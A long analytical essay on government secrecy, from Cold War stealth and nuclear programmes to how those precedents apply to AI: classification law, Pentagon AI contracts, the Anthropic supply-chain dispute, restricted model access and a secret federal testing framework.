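By then, spending on "black" programmes, an informal name for the most secret ones, had grown quickly. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989) cites the House Armed Services Committee's finding that it rose eightfold between 1981 and 1986, with much of the money going to the stealth bomber and a new cruise missile. In 1986 the committee's chairman, Les Aspin, and its senior Republican, William Dickinson, argued that the Pentagon could declassify 70% of the funds under special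 access rules without harming national security. *Lifting the Veil*, a Los Angeles Times commentary on their argument, said there was a strong case for telling Congress more about the bomber.

The Pentagon replied that even budget totals could show an enemy which fields of research the country was concentrating on. Maroni thinks this argument may be valid for programmes whose existence the Pentagon denies, but less so for a bomber that everyone knows about. Brown's acknowledgement therefore weakened the case for hiding the bomber's cost, even though he had not revealed the cost.

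Congress then used its power over the budget. The defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 required the Pentagon to report every special access programme to the leaders of the four main defence committees, and to notify them of new ones. It also stated that publishing the B-2's total cost, annual budget and general schedule would do no harm. In December 1988, more than eight years after stealth was acknowledged, the Air Force released an estimate of $516 million per aircraft, and raised it to $532 million six months later.

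By 1989 any member of Congress could ask to see data on the B-2, the F-117 and three other programmes. Members outside the four committees generally got no data on the rest. A committee's leaders could recommend that the Pentagon brief a colleague, but the Pentagon made the final decision.

It is hard to tell how well the few people with access oversaw these programmes. Some committee staff told Maroni that they examined secret programmes more carefully than ordinary ones because so few people could share the work, but nobody outside the process could check whether they did.

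GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon could not say how many such programmes it had and, for security reasons, kept no complete list of them. The House committee reported that government inspectors had never visited a quarter of contractors' special access operations and had visited another quarter only once. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) records that auditing improved over the next few years, partly because Congress had complained so much.

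Legislators who know about a classified programme do not always want it made public. In October 1988 Aspin and his Senate counterpart, Sam Nunn, objected when the Pentagon planned to reveal the F-117. The Los Angeles Times' *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing* reports that they warned the disclosure could harm national security and look like political exploitation of a defence project. One Democratic aide complained that the plan was meant to help Vice President George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign. The Pentagon did not reveal the aircraft until after the election.

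### A contract dispute that no court could settle

In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas (now part of Boeing) a fixed-price contract worth $4.8 billion to develop the A-12, a carrier-based stealth aircraft. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years late and spending at least $120 million a month. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, after they had spent $3.88 billion. It held the companies at fault and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion of the $2.68 billion it had paid them.

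The companies sued, arguing that the government had withheld what it already knew about building stealth aircraft and that this excused their failure. American courts accept such a defence if the government withheld knowledge that was vital to the job and difficult to find elsewhere. Because the Pentagon had acknowledged the F-117 and the B-2, the companies could point to two programmes that might have produced this knowledge. But they also had to show what the Air Force had learned from those programmes, and that was classified.

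The government gave ten members of the companies' legal team access to material on both aircraft. In March 1993 a former Navy official, testifying under oath, revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to know. The transcript circulated widely, and lawyers quoted it in public court filings, before security officials noticed a month later. After more secrets came out in July, the Air Force warned that even innocuous questions were too risky, and the trial court ended that part of the inquiry. The court later concluded that any ruling on the companies' defence would be "a sham", because too many of the facts that might decide it were secret.

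The court first awarded the companies $1.2 billion, the difference between what they had spent and what the Navy had paid. An appeal court reversed this, and later rulings held the companies in default while still refusing to consider their defence. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. It held that if secrecy prevents a court from hearing a plausible defence, the court should not enforce the claim and should leave the money where it is. The Navy therefore could not recover its $1.35 billion, and the companies could not collect their $1.2 billion. Justice Antonin Scalia called this "rough, very rough, equity". The two sides settled in 2014, and no court ever decided whether the Air Force's secrecy had helped to ruin the A-12.

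The justices also worried that each claim of secrecy can itself reveal information. Officials had let the lawyers see files on the B-2 and the F-117 but continued to withhold other information. From this, the justices concluded in their published opinion that the government probably had other stealth programmes at the time.

In a criminal case, the government must drop the charge if it will not produce secret evidence that the accused reasonably needs. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives the example of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. Prosecutors dropped some charges against North because the documents they needed were classified. An administration that can withhold the documents therefore has some control over whether its own officials stand trial.

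### Auditors and the nuclear rocket

In 1987 the Pentagon's missile defence organisation began Timber Wind, a special access programme to develop a nuclear-powered rocket for intercepting ballistic missiles. The organisation budgeted about $139 million over five years and told only about 100 people that the programme had begun.

Congress ordered an outside technical review in 1988. In January 1991 the reviewers, the Defense Science Board, advised the Pentagon to lift the special access rules so that people could openly debate the rocket, including its risks to health and safety. The board also thought that NASA might have as much use for the technology as the missile defence programme did.

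The Pentagon had still not lifted the rules on 3 April, when the *New York Times* reported the programme on its front page. Someone with access had given information to Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and had no permission to receive it. A month later the missile defence organisation decided to end the special protection. Thirty years later, Aftergood wrote for FAS that the article had led to declassification. The article probably sped up a decision that Congress and the board were already pressing for.

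Aftergood then complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal auditor. The inspector general's report, *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992), concluded that the department had been "overly cautious" and had not adequately justified the extra secrecy. The auditors found unclassified studies of the reactor technology going back to 1956, including one on using it for missile defence. The ordinary rules for Restricted Data could have protected the nuclear details, and nobody had recorded why those rules were not enough. Officials said they had examined the question closely, but had no documents to show it.

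The auditors also found that some officials had feared the Soviet Union would think the rocket violated the treaty limiting missile defences. One of these officials said this fear had helped to justify the special secrecy rules. The auditors rejected this justification because the executive order on classification forbids using secrecy to conceal violations of the law. They also criticised the Air Force, which took over the project in October 1991, for refusing to admit its connection with Timber Wind because of the leak. The order also forbids classifying information to avoid embarrassment.

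The auditors did not uphold all of Aftergood's charges. They found no improper tests, and no proof that the Pentagon had originally classified the programme to avoid controversy or had failed to keep Congress informed. The officials responsible for the secrecy rejected the main finding.

This oversight was useful because the auditors could compare the official reasons for secrecy with the secrets themselves. But it came after the Pentagon had budgeted the $139 million, and it began with a complaint from an outsider who had learned of the programme through a leak. GAO had started its own review of special access programmes in March 1991, so someone might eventually have asked the same questions. The public also depends on officials to release what auditors find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Inspector General Reviewing B-21 Secrecy* reports that the inspector general's review of secrecy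 around the B-21, the newest stealth bomber and one the Air Force openly acknowledges, was itself classified.

### Arguing about the hydrogen bomb without the technical facts

The public had no chance to debate the atomic bomb before the United States used it. By the late 1940s many physicists wanted a democratic debate before the government built the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and in 1950 there was a brief one. Wellerstein describes what people could and could not discuss. They could argue that the bomb would be a weapon of genocide, or that the Soviet Union would feel compelled to build one if the United States did.

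Two technical objections to the hydrogen bomb remained secret from the public. First, hydrogen bombs might put the United States at a disadvantage, because so many of its cities stood close together on the coasts that they were more exposed than Soviet ones. Officials discussed this vulnerability in private meetings. Second, building the new weapon would slow the production of atomic bombs while the American stockpile was still small.

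Both objections concerned whether the bomb would make Americans safer, so hiding them could make the debate look like a choice between security and conscience. Officials had a good reason to hide the second objection, because explaining it might have shown the Soviet Union how few atomic bombs the United States had. The reason for hiding the first was weaker, since anyone could find the cities on a map.

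The gag order on scientists covered only technical information, but in practice it was hard to tell what counted as technical, which must have discouraged cautious scientists from discussing policy too.

Quist thinks secrecy may have changed the result of a very close presidential election ten years later. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. American spy planes had gathered evidence against this, but Richard Nixon, the incumbent party's candidate, could not use it. By the time of the vote the U-2 flights were public knowledge, but their findings were still classified.

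### Pozen's case against deep secrets

Pozen argues that governments have good reasons for many secrets but seldom for deep ones, whose existence outsiders do not suspect. Officials often say they need privacy to speak frankly, but that requires hiding only what they say, not the fact that they are meeting. The public knows that Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and the justices still seem able to speak their minds.

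Deep secrecy also deprives officials of information. An expert who has never heard of a plan can't warn them of a flaw in it. Officials with doubts have few colleagues to turn to, so they may be more likely to go to the press. Pozen cites Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who called the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme under President George W. Bush.

Freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits are poor remedies for deep secrets, because people can use them only if they already know roughly what to ask for. Pozen therefore proposes four ways for officials to disclose more before anyone asks.

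- **Disclosing that a secret exists.** Congress can require the executive to publish the types of things it does, its reasons and the legal authority it claims, while it withholds the particulars. Sweden's government departments go further and keep an official register of their documents, though they need not release every document on it.
- **Consulting Congress.** If telling the public is too dangerous, officials should tell legislators. Since 2008 four congressional committees have received the important rulings of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, while the public is guaranteed only statistics.
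- **Internal checks.** If officials cannot tell Congress, they should consult other agencies, or at least more people in their own.
- **Changes in bureaucratic culture.** Rules achieve little if officials habitually hide whatever they can.

Timber Wind shows how easily an internal check can fail. The Defense and Energy departments had a joint committee to settle which of them was responsible for each missile defence technology, but nobody presented Timber Wind to it. Pozen admits that officials may also ignore a duty to report, and that outsiders might never find out. The duty still makes concealment riskier, because an official who hides a programme would be breaking the law.

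### Can admitting that a programme exists do the harm?

When the *Washington Post* described a stealth bomber on 14 August 1980, General Richard Ellis, who commanded the American bomber force, urged the Air Force to discredit the story. He wrote that giving the Soviet Union years of warning would "sound the death knell of that system". Brown and Perry thought the real danger lay in the technical details, which would help Soviet engineers design countermeasures. They wanted to admit that stealth existed and keep the rest strictly secret.

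The House subcommittee that investigated the leaks was much closer to Ellis's view. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure* quotes the subcommittee's judgement that Brown's announcement "did serious damage" to the country's security. Later events favour Brown. F-117s attacked Baghdad in January 1991, more than ten years after the announcement, and Iraq shot down no stealth aircraft in that war. The Soviet Union might have built better defences than Iraq had, but it had already been reading about stealth since 1975.

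Pozen accepts that a few secrets have to be deep. In the example of the CIA assassination plot, even a vague warning would put people on their guard. Among technologies, the case for deep secrecy is strongest where a rival can respond quickly and cheaply. A government that learns an enemy can read its messages only has to change its cipher, whereas the Soviet Union would have had to rebuild a continent's air defences to stop stealth bombers.

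Telling only Congress avoids some of this danger but adds people who might leak. Perry said stealth would not stay secret, partly because a growing number of people in Congress and elsewhere had been briefed on it. On 20 August he briefed the House Armed Services Committee and stressed the need for absolute secrecy, and that evening ABC News showed drawings of the aircraft. But the *Post* had published its story six days earlier. Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, testified that Pentagon and White House sources had told him President Carter had decided to leak some of the information. Carter denied this, and the investigators did not establish who was responsible.

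### Can an admission quiet people without informing them?

Governments sometimes acknowledge a secret to stop people from asking about the rest of it. In a passage that FAS quotes, Wellerstein writes that "disclosure could be a form of control as well". Brown told Congress that his announcement was a "firebreak" to stop technical details from spreading. Groves had published the Smyth Report on the atomic bomb partly for the same reason.

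Brown's attempt did not work at first. The House Armed Services Committee found that the press conference only drew more attention to stealth, and doubted that a simple "no comment" could have done more harm. But the attention gave the public little basis for judging the programme. People heard that the United States had a remarkable new weapon, but did not learn what the bomber would cost until years later.

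An announcement like Brown's therefore falls well short of what Pozen proposes. Brown chose which facts to release, and most of them were flattering. Under a reporting law, Congress decides what the executive must keep disclosing, even when it is unfavourable.

### The Openness Initiative

The largest American attempt to change the culture of nuclear secrecy came from inside the government. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, began her Openness Initiative with a press conference on 7 December 1993 and released more information over the next few years. She disclosed a complete list of American nuclear tests with their explosive power, the country's stocks of highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium, and most of the classified research on laser fusion. Her department also spent a year reviewing what it still needed to classify. A *Washington Times*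 columnist compared the first release to the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Wellerstein judges that the initiative had limited lasting effect. Nobody could take back what O'Leary had released, but her successors behaved more like her predecessors. He describes secrecy as "sticky" and finds that critics who join the government often adapt to it.

Aftergood, who watched the initiative closely, accepts that its lasting effect was limited but thinks Wellerstein undersells it. In his FAS review of Wellerstein's history, he calls it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report. He thinks O'Leary succeeded partly because she recognised that different groups wanted different secrets. Environmentalists wanted environmental information, arms control experts wanted stockpile figures, and there was no demand for much of the remaining technical data.

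Aftergood concludes that who runs an agency matters more than how its secrecy rules are worded, since officials can ignore a good rule. That would also explain why the initiative faded. It depended on O'Leary, and the next secretary could set other priorities.

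## How far do these cases apply to molecular manufacturing and AI?

In 2007 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which called for research into the risks and benefits of advanced nanotechnology, published a fictional history of a secret military programme to develop molecular manufacturing. In this imagined technology, tiny machines build products with molecular precision. Nobody has yet shown such a machine in public. CRN drew on more than fifty people from six continents to write this and seven other scenarios, according to the introduction to the series, *Nano Tomorrows*. Their only guideline was that the technology should arrive by 2022, and CRN stressed that the scenarios were not predictions.

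### A secret nanofactory

Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007) reprints the story, in which terrorists attack four American cities in 2014 with small 3D-printed drones. Congress restricts civilian fabrication, and the president orders a secret project to develop molecular manufacturing for military and intelligence use. The first working factory is ready in 2017. The president decides that the public may learn of it only if using it openly would bring a "minimum strategic advantage". In 2019 the Pentagon and the NSA begin spreading millions of tiny surveillance devices across the United States, many disguised as ordinary radio tags on consumer goods.

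In January 2021, hobbyists in Texas wonder why the tags on cereal boxes behave oddly, and find the devices. The government blames China, which has just used similar technology to disarm North Korea. Journalists, records requests and a civilian hack link the data to the NSA, and the president has to admit that the programme exists. People then ask why the government withheld a technology that could have made solar panels for pennies during an oil shortage.

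Most of these steps have precedents. Hobbyists tracked spy satellites that officials would not discuss, and the CIA told a false story about its submarine salvage ship. Harold Brown confirmed stealth in 1980 after leaks had made a denial hard to believe. The Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop private centrifuge research and then continued the research alone, much as the fictional government shuts civilian workshops while it builds its own machines. Astronomers waited nine years for the Pentagon's method of making artificial stars, although most of them seem to have been more pleased than angry when they got it.

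The story differs most from history in having no rumours. For almost seven years nobody outside suspects anything, whereas the Soviet Union heard of stealth within a year of the first studies. Domestic surveillance is also the kind of secret that insiders feel bound to expose, as Edward Snowden did with PRISM, yet no insider in the story talks. The scenario compares the president's caution to the handling of Enigma, the German cipher that Britain broke in the Second World War. Enigma is probably the best precedent for such a long silence, since thousands of people worked on the codebreaking and the public did not learn of it until the 1970s. But they were protecting a success against a wartime enemy, while the insiders in the story are concealing domestic surveillance with bugs in cereal boxes.

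The story also has no contractors. In the historical cases, private companies built most of the secret American technology, and their staff and suppliers helped make it visible. The fictional project needs none because its machines do the manufacturing. It goes from design to deployment in six weeks, while the F-117 stealth aircraft took 31 months from contract to first flight.

CRN expected a tabletop factory to be able to copy itself in less than a day. If the factory and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be about a billion factories after 30 days (2^30), given enough raw material. A thief would need only one machine and very little tacit knowledge, the practical skill that makes a stealth aircraft hard to copy. Molecular manufacturing might therefore be easier to hide than stealth was, but a government would find it much harder to keep to itself once one machine got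 out. Governments already face the same difficulty with AI if a copy of a model gets out.

### What writers on AI take from the atomic bomb

People who write about AI policy often turn to nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found them divided over secrecy.

Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard's campaign before the war to persuade fellow physicists to withhold their results on nuclear fission. She judged his success limited or ambiguous, though the campaign probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists think harder about where their work might lead. Her judgement may slightly understate his success if withholding the graphite measurement did mislead the German programme.

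Toby Ord was more sceptical, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, so its rivals would stay close behind. A developer with rivals close behind would have little time for safety work, which is a problem for anyone who proposes to leave most of that work until just before AI becomes very powerful.

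Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe thought that secrecy could do harm even when it worked, by damaging an organisation's own deliberations and the trust countries need to cooperate. They listed excessive secrecy among the reasons for the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Their view doesn't contradict that of Grace and Ord, who were mainly asking whether secrecy works.

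Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose software that comes mostly from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to discredit, since a match and a mismatch both count in its favour. Hatz's reply also leaves open which lessons to trust, and Zaidi and Dafoe warned that there is only one history of the bomb to learn from.

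### Could the government classify AI research?

The born-secret doctrine covers only nuclear information, and the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A private AI company's discoveries normally fall outside both. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, considered what would happen if Congress created a scheme for AI like the one in the Atomic Energy Act. They think classification could keep dangerous methods from malicious users and foreign rivals, but they expect it to face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

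If the government tried to stop a researcher from publishing, a court would probably treat this as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Under the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Officials suing *The Progressive* over its article on the hydrogen bomb could point to what nuclear weapons had already done. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

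Mark and Scher draw a useful line between algorithms and weights, the numbers that training produces. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Mark and Scher read the rulings as protecting code that people use to communicate ideas, but not code that only instructs a machine. The First Amendment therefore probably protects training algorithms, which engineers discuss and teach in graduate courses, but probably not weights, since nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. This division would suit a government fairly well, since the weights are what a thief could use at once.

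Mark and Scher see fewer legal obstacles to licensing, which would require a company to show that a model was safe before releasing it, much as a manufacturer must certify an aircraft. A licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Courts have also accepted less certain dangers in such cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think that AI help with biological weapons would fit this precedent better than the more abstract fear of losing control of AI. Their main practical worry is that companies might make a rule obsolete before an agency can finish writing it.

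Their comparison of chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear science is less convincing. Nuclear science was the part of the bomb project that General Groves was most willing to release, and countries without a bomb mainly lacked materials and factories. By this analogy, a government should guard chips and weights first and worry less about published ideas.

A government could also avoid the constitutional question by using contracts, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the laser fusion company KMS. A company that wants something from the government has a reason to agree. Silex wanted to build a plant in the United States, and its owners accepted the classification of their private work on uranium enrichment. Several AI companies also want something from the government, namely the Pentagon's business.

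### Commercial models on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that these contracts became the basis of the AI tools on the department's classified networks. The Pentagon and the companies had announced the deals in very general terms. Biddle's news site, The Intercept, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The papers show, among other things, that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

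Military AI is an unusual open secret. Stealth aircraft began in a secret programme, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT before the Pentagon put a version of it on classified networks. The technology and many of its abilities are public, and the secrets concern what the military does with it and on what terms.

In one public dispute over those terms, Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. The court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply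 chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

By then, about 90% of the classified work done with Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system, had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that relying on one company's model had been a mistake.

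Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, sees the dispute as a sign that AI is splitting permanently into a commercial track, which uses public data and public tests, and a classified track, which trains on intelligence files and operational records. The public cannot see or measure what the classified track achieves. Grogan expects it to produce the most consequential work of the next decade, because governments have taken control of the strategic uses of every dual-use technology that changed the balance of power. Grogan also notes that on 28 February, the day after the government excluded Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that contained very similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and concludes that the dispute was really over whether a supplier or the state decides how the military uses AI.

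Grogan oversimplifies the history. Public-key encryption and the precise civilian GPS signal became freely available despite their obvious military value, and Grogan concedes that the government failed in practice to control encryption. Evidence from 2026 also shows classified networks running adapted commercial models rather than a separate and superior technology. Grogan thought that models with downloadable weights had caught up with the best closed models, and that governments would prefer them because no supplier can withdraw them. By December 2026, however, the best downloadable models were some months behind the best closed ones.

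Government users do not always have the better tools either. The Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). It gained an OpenAI product at the end of August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Yet one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not run agents or work inside an inbox. This is one person's impression of an unclassified system. Models trained on secret data may be doing things that outsiders cannot measure, and the public evidence would look much the same if they were.

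### Stronger models than the public can use

The leading AI companies have stronger models than they have released, and they give some customers more access than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

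This closely resembles the old arrangement for GPS, in which the same satellites gave the public a weaker signal and approved users a better one. But the government decided who got the better GPS signal, whereas a company decides who gets Mythos. GPS users could also measure how much accuracy they were losing, while an ordinary Fable user cannot easily tell what Mythos would have done with the same request.

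Outside reviewers can examine withheld material on the public's behalf, as five experts once did for the NSA's secret cipher Skipjack. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a verdict on Anthropic's risk report. Some of the evidence behind the verdict remained secret, so readers had to take it partly on trust.

The US government has kept its framework for testing new AI models secret. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing these models by their deadline of 1 August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use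 it. The White House had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published. The large companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely been left out. The government may have a reason to hide particular tests, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that is a poor reason to hide which models the framework covers or what happens when one fails. The patent office's secret list of sensitive technologies creates the same difficulty for small inventors, who cannot plan around rules they have not seen.

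### What is different about AI

Most AI secrets belong to companies. Most historically valuable government records become public eventually, but a company never has to declassify a trade secret. Congress receives regular reports on most special access programmes, but not on unreleased models. The Intercept could use a records law to obtain the Pentagon's contracts because the Pentagon was a party to them, but that law would not have covered a company's internal safety tests. But companies compete for customers and staff, so they have reasons to advertise what their models can do and cannot easily stop engineers from taking ideas to a rival.

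Model weights are also much easier to copy than a centrifuge. Grogan notes that copying them takes minutes, and Hatz cites work finding no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model. A thief with enough chips could use a stolen model on the first day, but would need much more skill to build a successor.

The third difference is how close the competitors are. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, and Russia put a stealth aircraft into service about four decades after the first American one flew. In AI, a developer that withholds a model may have only months before someone else offers something similar, possibly with downloadable weights, so withholding it can hardly preserve a monopoly.

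AI may also change how hard it is to keep other secrets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo attributed "dysfunction" to outdated classification procedures. Software could check far more combinations of harmless-looking facts than a human reviewer can. Foreign intelligence services and hobbyists can run similar software on whatever the government has already released. An AI model has already traced the NSA's unexplained curve seeds, after people had failed for years.

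### Should companies restrict access?

A good reason to restrict a powerful model is that a company can widen access later, but nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Judge Warren reasoned similarly when he stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article. The argument is stronger for a model than it was for the article, because a reader of the article would still have needed a nuclear industry to build a bomb. In both cases, though, the same argument could justify withholding almost anything that someone calls dangerous.

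Restriction can also give defenders a head start. Suppose a restricted model is very good at finding flaws in software, and a freely available one will match it in six months. If approved organisations can find and fix the worst flaws in four months, they will finish before attackers get an equally capable model. If they need a year, attackers will have six months to exploit the flaws that remain. The benefit depends on how quickly the approved organisations work and whether the right ones have access. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on similar reasoning in December 2026 when they withheld the details of the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found.

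A government could go further and bring the most advanced work into a single national project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of misuse as low under such a project, because it could apply safeguards and limit the spread of the technology, and as high if the government mostly leaves companies alone. But they rate the risks of war, losing control of AI and permanent authoritarian rule as high under a national project. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who want the world to be able to halt AI development. Still, they suggest that keeping a technology away from terrorists can make other governments more afraid of it.

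Part of the case against restriction is that approval systems favour organisations the supplier already knows, just as clearances favour established defence contractors. Gross found that the secrecy orders of the Second World War drove small firms out of the affected fields more than larger ones. A researcher without access to a model like Mythos may likewise lose useful work, and may be unable to test the company's claims about it. A company can restrict access to a dangerous capability while publishing its test results and approval rules, which would answer some of these objections. But a legitimate researcher whom the company turned down would still have no court or inspector general to appeal to.
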